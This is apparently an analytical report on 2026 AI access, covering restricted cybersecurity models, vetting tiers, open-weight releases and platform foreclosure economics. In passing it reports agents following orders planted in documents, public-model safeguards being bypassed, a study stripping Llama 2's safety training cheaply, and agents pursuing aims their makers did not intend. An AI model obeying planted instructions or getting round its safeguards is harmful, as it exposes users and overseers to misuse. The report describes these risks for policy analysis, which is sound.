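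Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, picks out several rules that matter to a firm like the insurer. The code ranks above the insurer's instructions, which rank above the claims handler's preferences. Text from documents, websites and other AI systems has no authority by default, so an MAI model should ignore an order in a plumber's invoice. An agent working alone must have an agreed stopping point and can't continue past it without new permission. A model should fail at its task if success would seriously violate the code, so an unfinished job may mean the model is working as Microsoft intended.

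Microsoft isn't yet using its code of conduct to train its models. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that a revised version, due towards the end of 2026, will guide development from 2027. Hennis adds that the code doesn't cover other firms' models that Microsoft hosts. The code therefore doesn't apply when Copilot sends a user's request to Claude. Hennis also says the code doesn't change anyone's legal or contractual duties.

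| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test advanced models and rate their dangers | Whether Microsoft publishes a rating and a summary of results for each model | Whether the tests brought out the model's full abilities |
| Pause if it can't reduce a risk | Very little, unless Microsoft announces a pause | Whether a model ever came close |
| Refuse to help with attacks or weapons | How the released model responds to test requests | How unreleased versions behave |
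| Ignore orders in documents and stop when told | The behaviour of agents built on the MAI API | Behaviour in situations the testers didn't think of |
| Use the code in training from 2027 | Whether behaviour changes between versions | How much the code influenced the training |

The code is easier to test than the framework, because anyone with an account can give an MAI agent a stopping point and see whether it stops. Hennis recommends that buyers treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends and compare it with what they observe.

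Microsoft controls the access needed to check the framework's ratings. Its own experts, separate from the team that built the model, decide whether to involve outside testers, who sometimes use the model and sometimes only review Microsoft's results. Executives make the final release decision, under internal audit and board oversight. Mustafa Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that coordination on safety between the leading labs would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. If Microsoft did that before each release, outsiders could compare a rating with the test results behind it.

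## Who can use the most powerful models?

Almost anyone can use a frontier model, but their makers limit some abilities, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, to users they have vetted. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has been open to Bedrock customers since 8 September 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Customers who want Astra to help simulate an attack on their own computers need separate approval from OpenAI.

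### Six levels of access

| Level | What the user must show | Price | What the user accepts | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free consumer product | Contact details and a minimum age | Nothing | Usage rules and tight limits; often training on chats unless the user opts out | The company closes the account |
| Paid subscription | The same, plus a way to pay | Often about $20 a month, more for heavy use | The same rules, with higher limits | The user stops paying or breaks the rules |
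| Open API | A developer account, sometimes an identity document | Per token | Responsibility for what the developer's product does | The supplier blocks the account or retires the model |
| Enterprise contract | A business that passes the seller's checks | Negotiated, often with minimum spending | A code of conduct and security terms | The contract runs out, or one side ends it |
| Restricted access | Identity, purpose and good security | Per token, sometimes above the normal price | Approved uses only, with monitoring | The company withdraws approval, or a government steps in |
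| Internal use only | A job at the company that made the model | Nothing | The company's own rules | The employee loses permission |

At the first two levels, the company knows little about its users beyond how to contact or charge them. It asks developers for slightly more information. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government identity document before using some of its newest models through the API.

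Outsiders may not know that an internal model exists. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that a data leak revealed Anthropic's Mythos model in March 2026, before the company announced it. Safety concerns can also keep a model internal longer than planned. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra in August because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Its general release on Bedrock came about a month later.

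### Why cybersecurity is hard to restrict

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Security staff look for vulnerabilities in their own systems and often write exploits to find out which ones are dangerous. Criminals need the same two skills, so a model maker can't remove these skills from a model without making it less useful to security staff, and can only try to control who uses the model.

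On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended, so a company with alert security staff might have stopped them. But the institute hadn't planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one. At $168 an attempt, a criminal could attack 1,000 companies for about $168,000 and would need only a few of them to be careless. The main reason for restricting access is that, with the safeguards off, an attacker no longer needs much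 skill or money.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Nolan (2026) reported the company's concern that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without finding the problem.

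Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access too. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens, five times Sol's summer price, and $125 per million output tokens. They could use the model through Anthropic, Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry, but Anthropic chose the participants.

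Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company looked for organisations whose software many others rely on. For most of the partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group covered more than 15 countries and, according to a Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac (2026), included Samsung and NATO.

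On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The two names now refer to one model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms for the latest version. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Fable 5.1 declined high-risk cybersecurity and life-science requests or passed them to a Claude Opus model, while Mythos 5.1 answered more of them. The public therefore has access to the same powerful model as the vetted partners, and the restriction depends on Fable's safeguards. Attackers have repeatedly bypassed such safeguards, as the last section described.

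The US government then suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an export control directive. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, and Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September. Customers can therefore lose access to even an ordinary public model when neither the supplier nor the platform wants to withdraw it.

In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Glasswing members moved into the Specialized Access tier. Life scientists have a separate programme. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. For firms that don't want Anthropic to keep their data, it is developing a system that runs automated checks on prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure.

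Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than the Mythos Preview, so getting approval is now a bigger obstacle than price for many organisations.

### GPT-6 Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. In its lower tier, Blue, some general models refuse fewer requests from defenders. The higher tier, Red, also gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each tier's models completed requests such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

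| | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Anyone; no application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Intended work | Ordinary code review and fixes | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | Simulated attacks, writing exploits |
| Advanced requests completed, August 2026 | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

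For attack techniques, having Blue access is almost the same as having no special access. OpenAI designed this test around those techniques, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with malware analysis or the other defensive work it is meant for.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of the year, on 5 November. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Google's comparable programme, Fairwind, offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

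#### Who qualifies

Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections wants to check its computer systems. Its developers can review code with an ordinary account, and they could use Blue to study a virus found on an employee's laptop. The insurer needs Red to simulate a break-in with one of OpenAI's cyber models. It could instead hire a security firm that has Red, because the rules allow tests on someone else's systems with explicit permission.

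OpenAI asks applicants who they are, what they want to do and which account they will use. It also considers how much the applicant could improve security for others, which probably favours large software makers and security companies. Buying OpenAI's other products doesn't guarantee approval. An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is present at sign-in. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to meet the account-security requirements or lose access.

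Customers need a further approval beyond Red to use GPT-6 Cyber, and they can reach it through the API only from approved network addresses. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* adds that Red customers must use single sign-on with multi-factor authentication. These rules help stop a criminal with a stolen password from using a bank's approval.

Vetting users doesn't remove every risk, because an agent may do something its user never asked for. OpenAI names misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers and users didn't intend) as risks of reduced safeguards. It encourages customers to have software review an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

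#### Access through Amazon

Daybreak models first became available on Amazon Bedrock in August, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber followed on 1 December, less than four weeks after its launch. Amazon customers have to enrol in Daybreak, either with a form or through their Amazon account team. oaoage's *GPT-6 Cyber・Sol・Luna が Amazon Bedrock に* (2026) explains that after OpenAI approves them, they must also request access from Amazon. Either company can therefore refuse a customer access.

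A company might still prefer this route because its security staff already know Amazon's controls. HKU SPACE's *Accelerate cyber defense with OpenAI and AWS* (2026), a copy of an Amazon post, says that security teams want to keep code and the details of unfixed flaws in an environment they control and can audit.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reports that OpenAI is offering up to $25 million in credits to Amazon customers in essential services, with $50,000 for each eligible customer, which is enough for 500 organisations. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Cyber at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. At that price, the 30-step agent task from the section on running models would cost $18 without caching, so $50,000 would pay for about 2,800 such tasks. A large software company could use that up quickly, but it would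 last a local water utility much longer.

### Price, place and ownership

Most people never need a cyber model, and their access depends on more ordinary things, such as price. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is more than a fifth of the average income in a country at the World Bank's upper limit for low-income status, about $1,100 a year. Free products reduce this barrier but have tighter limits.

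Token quotas also limit access, especially while chips are scarce. AWS's *Daybreak Red* says these quotas can depend on region and payment history, so a new company may start with less capacity than an established one, even at the same price.

The location of the servers also limits who can use a model. Amazon's page lists GPT-5.6 Cyber only in Ohio, so a European bank that must keep its code in the European Union couldn't use it through Bedrock. Amazon has announced that it would process requests within India for Terra and Luna, the two weaker models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Microsoft's Asia-Pacific data zone, which opened in the summer, may not satisfy a rule that data must stay in one country.

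A customer's language affects both how well a model works and how much it costs. Models learn less about languages with little text online, and they often split those languages into more tokens. Petrov and colleagues (2023) found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same text. Newer models split text more evenly across languages, but a customer who needs twice as many tokens for the same text pays twice as much and reaches their usage quota twice as fast.

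Model makers exclude some countries altogether. OpenAI blocked API traffic from mainland China in July 2024, while Microsoft said its own service for eligible customers there hadn't changed, so access to the same model could depend on which company sold it. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported countries, including China, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese-owned software firm in Singapore can therefore lose access that a locally owned firm keeps. Ownership rules stop companies from using foreign subsidiaries to avoid country restrictions, but they also block subsidiaries that have no connection with the military or government that the rules are aimed at.

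In January 2026, Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The figure was 64.0% in the United Arab Emirates but only 28.3% in the United States, which suggests that having the leading AI companies nearby doesn't by itself lead to wide use. Microsoft based these estimates partly on data from its own products and adjusted them for differences in device use, so small differences between countries may not be reliable.

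### Open-weight models

Nobody needs a vendor's approval to run a model whose weights are on the internet, but these models lag behind the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Models that laboratories keep for internal use may be further ahead.

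In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that lag also applies to Claude Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have reached its April abilities in October or November. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months. Restricting access therefore probably gives defenders a head start of months rather than years, unless open-weight models start improving more slowly or their developers stop releasing the most capable versions.

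A company can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, because anyone can copy the weights. It can delete its download page or end the licence, but existing copies will keep working and criminals will ignore the licence. Cloud companies can stop hosting the model, which inconveniences their customers, but people with their own chips can still run it. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it fits on two chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, with some room for the cache.

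People who own a copy of a model can also remove its refusals. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. If a maker discovers that a published model is dangerous, it can't fix the copies already in use, whereas OpenAI can change Astra's safeguards for every customer at once.

The permanence of an open-weight release also attracts many legitimate users. If the insurer runs its claims agent on such a model, neither a supplier nor an export order can switch the agent off. Researchers can study the model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on the same version.

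The Republican chairs of two House committees reported on 20 November that American start-ups and large firms are choosing Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These examples show that well-known firms use the models, but not what share of American AI use depends on them.

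The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American alternatives. Running the weights on an American server keeps a customer's data away from the Chinese maker, so the main remaining concern is how the model behaves. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. The test covered one company's model more than a year ago, so firms considering Kimi or another current model would need to test it themselves.

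### Does restriction help defenders?

Supporters of restricted access argue that it gives defenders time to fix software before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic says Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. That is good evidence that defenders used the time, but much weaker evidence that they made software safe, because they must still check, report and fix what the models find. Anthropic says this work is now the bottleneck.

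The Linux results also suggest that a few months weren't enough. Mythos Preview had already found flaws in Linux by April, and the Linux Foundation was a launch partner, but OpenAI's researchers still found 588 previously unknown flaws that autumn. A useful test of Glasswing would be the share of the flaws it found for which users had installed fixes before comparable models became widely available.

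There is less direct evidence that restriction prevents attacks. The 1.5% completion rate for an ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol account means asking openly for advanced attack help usually fails. It doesn't measure how often requests succeed when someone disguises the purpose or splits the attack into harmless-looking steps. Nobody can easily count the attacks that would have happened with open access, so the case for restriction relies mostly on what the models can do in tests such as the AI Security Institute's.

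#### Advantages for the chosen firms

The same large companies tend to get access first. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and JPMorgan Chase work with restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. If these tools are as useful as their makers claim, a security company without them is at a disadvantage. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't solved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI published his comment to promote the model, so it is weak evidence of a typical gain.

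Customers can't normally build Daybreak into a product they sell. Security firms that want to can apply to a separate partner programme, where OpenAI decides whether they are a good fit. Besanson (2026) argues in *The Inference Bottleneck* that a supplier could use restricted tiers to weaken rivals (see the next section). So far, there is little evidence from sales or contracts that unapproved firms have lost business.

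Smaller defenders have a stronger complaint. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that companies with large security budgets get protection, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies depend on do not. Anthropic's own numbers partly support this. The company expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, but Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, or at most one partner for every thousand in need.

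Volunteers may also receive reports faster than they can deal with them. Suppose a large company's model finds 50 flaws in a small open-source project, and each takes four hours to check and fix. A maintainer with five hours a week would need 40 weeks, longer than the estimated head start over open-weight models. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and lets maintainers apply for access. That should help, but such a project may need money for people to write and review fixes more than it needs better ways to find flaws.

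#### Outside researchers

Independent researchers depend on the companies whose models they want to examine. An individual can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Red, so a researcher working alone normally can't test how OpenAI's cyber models behave. Even with ordinary models, a researcher who deliberately tries to get harmful answers can lose their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that this threat discourages useful work, and proposed that companies promise not to suspend or sue people who do safety research in good faith.

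The AI Security Institute was able to run its test with Astra's safeguards off, which ordinary account holders can't do. It is a public body, so its results are more independent than a company's own, but few others can reproduce them. Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Anthropic lists a score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a cybersecurity benchmark, against 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, but the two laboratories' scores come from different tasks. A researcher with access to both models could give them the same tasks and see which is more capable. Anthropic has said that future expansions of Glasswing will give priority to safety testers, among others, but not how many it will admit or whether they can publish their results freely.

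## Can a platform owner favour its own products?

Microsoft sells developers the models and computing power they need to build AI assistants, and it also sells Copilot, which competes with some of those assistants. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier uses its control over an input to weaken rivals who need it.

Suppose a start-up sells an office assistant that runs on Foundry. Microsoft could give it slower answers, lower token limits or late access to new features, which would make the product worse without lowering the start-up's bill. Microsoft could also include Copilot in an office subscription that the start-up's customers already have. Companies with restricted models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, could keep the best one for their own products and a few partners. Model makers that sell through a platform are also at risk, because its router can send requests to the owner's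 models instead of theirs.

Platform owners sometimes compete with the firms that depend on them. Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu (2018) found in *Competing with Complementors* that Amazon tended to start selling the more successful products offered by independent sellers on its marketplace. The affected sellers then did less to grow on the marketplace, though buyers paid less for shipping.

Holding a rival back also costs the owner money. The start-up pays Microsoft for the tokens it uses, and if poor service drives it to Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft loses that income.

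### When worse service pays

Besanson weighs these two effects in a mathematical model. One firm supplies an AI model and sells its own app, while rivals pay for access to the AI model and sell competing apps. The owner chooses how good a service each app gets, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines speed, reliability, length limits and features. The gap between the service it gives its own app and the service it gives rivals is

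(1/γ) × {α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] − p × ρ × η / q}

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| γ | How steeply the owner's costs rise as service improves | 1 |
| α | Share of an app's quality that comes from the model service (the rest comes from the app maker's own work) | 0.8 |
| m | Owner's profit on each sale of its own app | 1 |
| S | Owner's share of the app market | 0.4 |
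| s | Each rival's share | 0.05 |
| p | What a rival pays for access | Varies |
| ρ | Chance that a rival uses the platform | 0.5 |
| η | Percentage by which that chance rises when service improves by 1% | 0.5 |
| q | Quality of the service rivals get | To be worked out |

The part before the minus sign is what the owner's app gains from the gap, because better service for the app attracts customers and worse service for rivals pushes some of their customers to it. The part after the minus sign is the access income the owner loses when worse service drives rivals away.

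Because q appears in the formula, the gap has to be worked out in steps. The owner gives its own app a service of α × m × S × (1 − S) / γ, which is 0.192 here. The profit it gains by making one rival's service worse is α × m × S × s, or 0.016 per unit of quality. Rivals' service then solves

q² + 0.016q = 0.25p

At an access price of 0.04, q is about 0.092. The table shows the results at three prices, with market shares held fixed.

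| Access price | Owner's app | Rivals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.192 | 0.092 | 0.100 |
| 0.15 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.006 |
| 0.20 | 0.192 | 0.216 | None |

The owner has more reason to serve rivals well when they pay more, and no reason to discriminate against them above a price of about 0.16. The gap between how it treats its own app and rivals' apps also shrinks when its own app is less profitable. At the lowest price, halving m to 0.5 removes the gap almost completely. If rivals were twice as quick to leave, the gap would fall to about 0.06.

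Most of the gap at the lowest price arises because the owner neglects customers who pay little, not because it wants to harm competitors. The insurer from the earlier sections doesn't compete with Copilot, so the owner gains nothing by making the insurer's service worse. Yet if the insurer paid the same 0.04 and were as ready to leave as the rivals, the formula would give it a service level of 0.100, only slightly better than the rivals' 0.092. Competition matters more when a rival is strong. A rival with 30% of the market instead of 5% would get only 0.063.

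If Copilot answers faster than the start-up's assistant, the reason may just be that Microsoft earns more from Copilot. A better test for foreclosure would be to compare how Microsoft serves the start-up with how it serves a customer that pays the same price but doesn't compete with it, such as the insurer.

### What the model leaves out

Besanson describes this single-author working paper as a study of mechanisms rather than a measurement. Its main simplification is to assume only one supplier. In reality, the start-up can buy the same GPT or Claude model from several clouds, which makes bad service riskier for any of them. Besanson accepts this, and expects foreclosure to matter most where a product relies heavily on features specific to one model.

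Rivals in the model also pay a flat fee for access. Real developers usually pay by the token, so a rival that loses users buys less from the platform, which gives the owner another reason to serve it well. All rivals in the model are alike, so the owner can't single out the most dangerous one, as a real platform could.

The paper's estimates for individual firms don't follow from its own formula. For Google, it assumes α = 0.80, m = 0.40 and γ = 1. The remaining factor in the first part of the formula, S × [(1 − S) + s], is at most 0.5, when Google and a single rival split the market equally. The gap is therefore at most 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, yet the paper reports about 0.27. With the 20 rivals the paper assumes for Google, the maximum falls to 0.084.

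Both maximums ignore the access income Google would lose. With the paper's standard values for that income, rivals would get a service of at least 0.158 and Google's own app would get at most 0.08. Under the formula, Google would then have no reason to discriminate, whatever its market share.

The paper estimates the total harm from discrimination at about $66 billion a year, but this depends on assumed losses of $12 to $18 per user. Some of the multiplication is also wrong. At $12 each, 5 billion Google users would lose $60 billion, but the paper lists $45 billion.

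Its account of Microsoft is also out of date. The claim that Microsoft has no foundation model of its own overlooked the Phi models even in April 2026, and it became plainly wrong when the MAI models arrived in June. The paper concludes that Microsoft is well placed to favour its own services but had held back by adding Claude to Copilot. Microsoft now has its own models to favour. The basic trade-off is still a useful guide to when foreclosure is profitable, but the rankings of firms are no longer useful.

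### Locked-in developers and hidden routing

A platform can treat developers well at first and worse later. In a two-period extension of Besanson's model, the owner offers equal service while rivals are deciding where to build. Once they have built, the owner lowers their service until they are only just better off staying. Suppose a start-up could earn $50,000 a month on another cloud, but moving would cost it the equivalent of $10,000 a month. The owner can push the start-up's profit down to about $40,000 a month before it leaves.

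It is hard to detect when a platform owner favours its own products. In early 2026, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse before its successor came out, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. As Besanson notes, a shortage of chips or a change in what developers were asking for could look the same from outside.

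Anthropic may have a motive to favour its coding product, Claude Code, because it competes with tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot that use Claude through Anthropic's API. Besanson found no public evidence in April 2026 that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than those tools. Anthropic also had a good reason to serve its API customers well, since about 80% of its revenue came from businesses and developers.

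Routing is even harder to observe. In Besanson's model, the owner of an assistant compares the profit from handling a request with its own service to the fee for sending it elsewhere. The owner favours its own service more when that service is more profitable, when users are less attentive, and when outsiders can't see its routing choices.

Microsoft 365 Copilot fits these conditions fairly well, since software chooses the model for most queries. If an answer from Claude cost Microsoft 5 cents and one from an MAI model cost 2 cents (both figures are invented), Microsoft would save 3 cents each time it picked MAI, because the user's subscription fee is the same either way.

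The saving alone isn't evidence of foreclosure, because customers also benefit from a cheaper model that meets their needs if Microsoft passes on some of the saving. It would be worrying if the router picked MAI for requests where Claude gave clearly better answers and users would have preferred them. There is a precedent in search, where the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own shopping service above its rivals' in the results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

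### Keeping the best model back

Besanson treats restricted models separately because a rival can't make up for a missing ability by buying faster service. He describes a restriction with two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in ability between the restricted and public models, divided by the ability of the restricted one. If the restricted model scores 80 on a test and the public one scores 60, τ is 0.25. The second, κ, is the share of paying customers who are shut out. The owner's gain from foreclosure rises with either number, as long as the other is above zero.

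For Claude Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, Besanson estimates τ at 0.25 to 0.40 and sets κ at 0.95. This value of κ is too low. The programme had about 12 partners, and Besanson also reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so more than 99.9% of them were shut out. Correcting κ barely changes τ × κ, which Besanson uses to decide when regulators should look closer. With either value of κ, Mythos is above his suggested threshold of 0.2.

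The argument that restriction pays is weaker than the argument about poor service. Besanson argues that the owner gains by shutting out more customers, but he counts the app sales it takes from them and leaves out the fees they would have paid for the better model. Those fees could easily be larger than the sales, especially for a company such as Anthropic that earns most of its money by selling access to its models.

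He also expects the advantage to last as long as the owner withholds the model, which is true only if no other company catches up. Anthropic released a public version of the same model family two months after the preview, and OpenAI now sells its own cyber models to approved customers. An advantage of a few months can still help a security company win a multi-year contract.

Safety can justify a restriction even when the owner profits from it. Besanson's test is whether the owner publishes its reasons, admits competitors with a legitimate need, and explains what would lead to wider release. He judged that Project Glasswing met all three conditions in April, when its partners included Google and Microsoft. Both are large firms, though, so their inclusion is weak evidence of how a small competitor would fare.

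### Bundling with office software

A bundle can shut out a better product even if the owner never degrades anyone's service. Suppose an office worker would pay $12 a month for the start-up's assistant and $9 for Copilot, and each costs $5 a month to run. If Microsoft sells Copilot separately, it has to charge at least $5 to cover its costs. The start-up can win the customer at any price below $8, because its assistant is worth $3 more to the worker.

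Now suppose Microsoft includes Copilot in the office suite and offers no cheaper version without it. A customer who needs the suite already has Copilot, so the start-up's assistant is worth only the extra $3 to her. That is less than the $5 it costs to run, so the start-up loses the sale even though the customer prefers its product.

Bundles also have advantages. An assistant that comes with the suite can use existing files and permissions, and the customer has one bill and one contract. Whether the bundle harms competition depends largely on whether customers can buy the suite without the assistant at a fair discount.

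A British case about household subscriptions raises a similar issue. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is investigating whether Microsoft misled Microsoft 365 customers by obscuring a cheaper "Classic" plan when it raised prices and added Copilot (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over similar conduct in October 2025. Both are consumer protection cases about what Microsoft told its customers, so they won't settle whether the bundle harmed rival assistants.

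An earlier European case did concern competition. After Slack, a chat company, complained in 2020, Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would sell office suites without Teams at a lower price for seven years. A similar promise for Copilot would let the start-up compete for the money that customers save by buying the suite without it. But Microsoft didn't make the Teams promise until 2025, and a start-up may struggle to wait five years.

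### The case for owning both

A company that owns both the model and the app may build a better app because it doesn't pay itself a licence fee. Suppose an app earns 10 cents per query before model costs. The model costs 2 cents per query to run, and its maker charges 6 cents. Adapting the model to the app's users would cost $50,000 and bring in a million more queries. An independent app company would keep 4 cents from each, or $40,000 in total, so it wouldn't adapt the model. A company that owned both would keep 8 cents from each, or $80,000, for a profit of $30,000.

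Xu and colleagues also analyse integration in their model of how know-how ties a firm to one supplier. Integration removes the internal fee, so the firm does more adaptation early and gains more experience. But it also commits the firm to its own AI model, and the firm may miss a rival's that would be cheaper to adapt. In the example, the company would be worse off overall if staying with its own model later cost it more than the $30,000 it had gained.

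Which effect is larger depends on how much the firm learns from experience. Integration raises the companies' joint profit and benefits consumers when the firm learns a lot, but it can leave both worse off when the firm learns little.

Microsoft gets some of the gain while keeping some choice of models. It tunes MAI models for Excel and coding, pays OpenAI no share of revenue under their current contract, and still offers Claude in Copilot. This is good for Copilot, but its effect on the start-up is unclear. Xu and colleagues' model has only one app company, so an integrated firm has no competing apps to harm. Besanson's has only one supplier, so it leaves out the benefit of choosing between AI models. We therefore can't use either to judge whether the benefits of Microsoft's position outweigh the harm to its rivals.

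### What the authorities have found

#### United States

In a January 2025 staff report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC was concerned that the deals could limit other firms' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for the AI laboratories to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. The report doesn't find that any company broke the law. Some of its facts are out of date, because OpenAI now sells through all three companies' clouds.

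Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a separate, broad investigation of Microsoft covering cloud computing, software licensing and AI. There is little sign yet of a result. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that US technology leaders were still calling for regulators to step in in October 2026. They said in a survey that they chose Azure mainly to avoid fees. The survey shows that customers are unhappy with the terms, but customers who want lower prices have an obvious reason to complain. Contract prices for the same software on different clouds would be stronger evidence.

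#### United Kingdom

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025 and found that competition wasn't working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. The CMA also concluded that Microsoft's licensing terms made it more expensive to run products such as Windows Server on Amazon's and Google's clouds, which weakened both rivals as competitors to Azure. Microsoft disagreed and described the market as dynamic.

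This is foreclosure through price, with older software as the input. It matters for AI because a firm that keeps its databases on Azure to avoid extra licence fees has a reason to run its agents there too.

Instead of ordering a remedy, the CMA's inquiry recommended using a newer law. This law lets the CMA give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and lasting power in a digital activity, and then set rules for its conduct. The CMA has since opened an investigation under this law into Microsoft's business software, and responses came from bodies as small as a parish council, as Adshead (2026) reports in *The £1,100 lock-in*. Some responses also addressed AI.

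In October 2026, the CMA was concerned that Microsoft made it too difficult for customers to switch (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The company could receive the new status (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog*). The law normally allows nine months for an investigation, and this one was under way by June, so a decision is likely in early 2027.

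The CMA decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control of it.

#### European Union

The European Commission has gone furthest. On 8 December 2026 it named Azure and Amazon Web Services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that sets rules for the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to come under the DMA, according to El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026). The companies have until June 2027 to comply. Amazon plans to appeal, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud.

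The Commission opened its inquiries on 18 November 2025 and published preliminary findings on 25 June 2026. Neither service met the DMA's usual numerical thresholds, so the decision rests on a broader judgement about their size, their position between businesses and consumers, and how hard they are to leave. El Folio gives worldwide market shares of 28% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google in early 2026. Google's smaller share may help explain its exclusion, though its cloud revenue has since been growing much faster than the others'.

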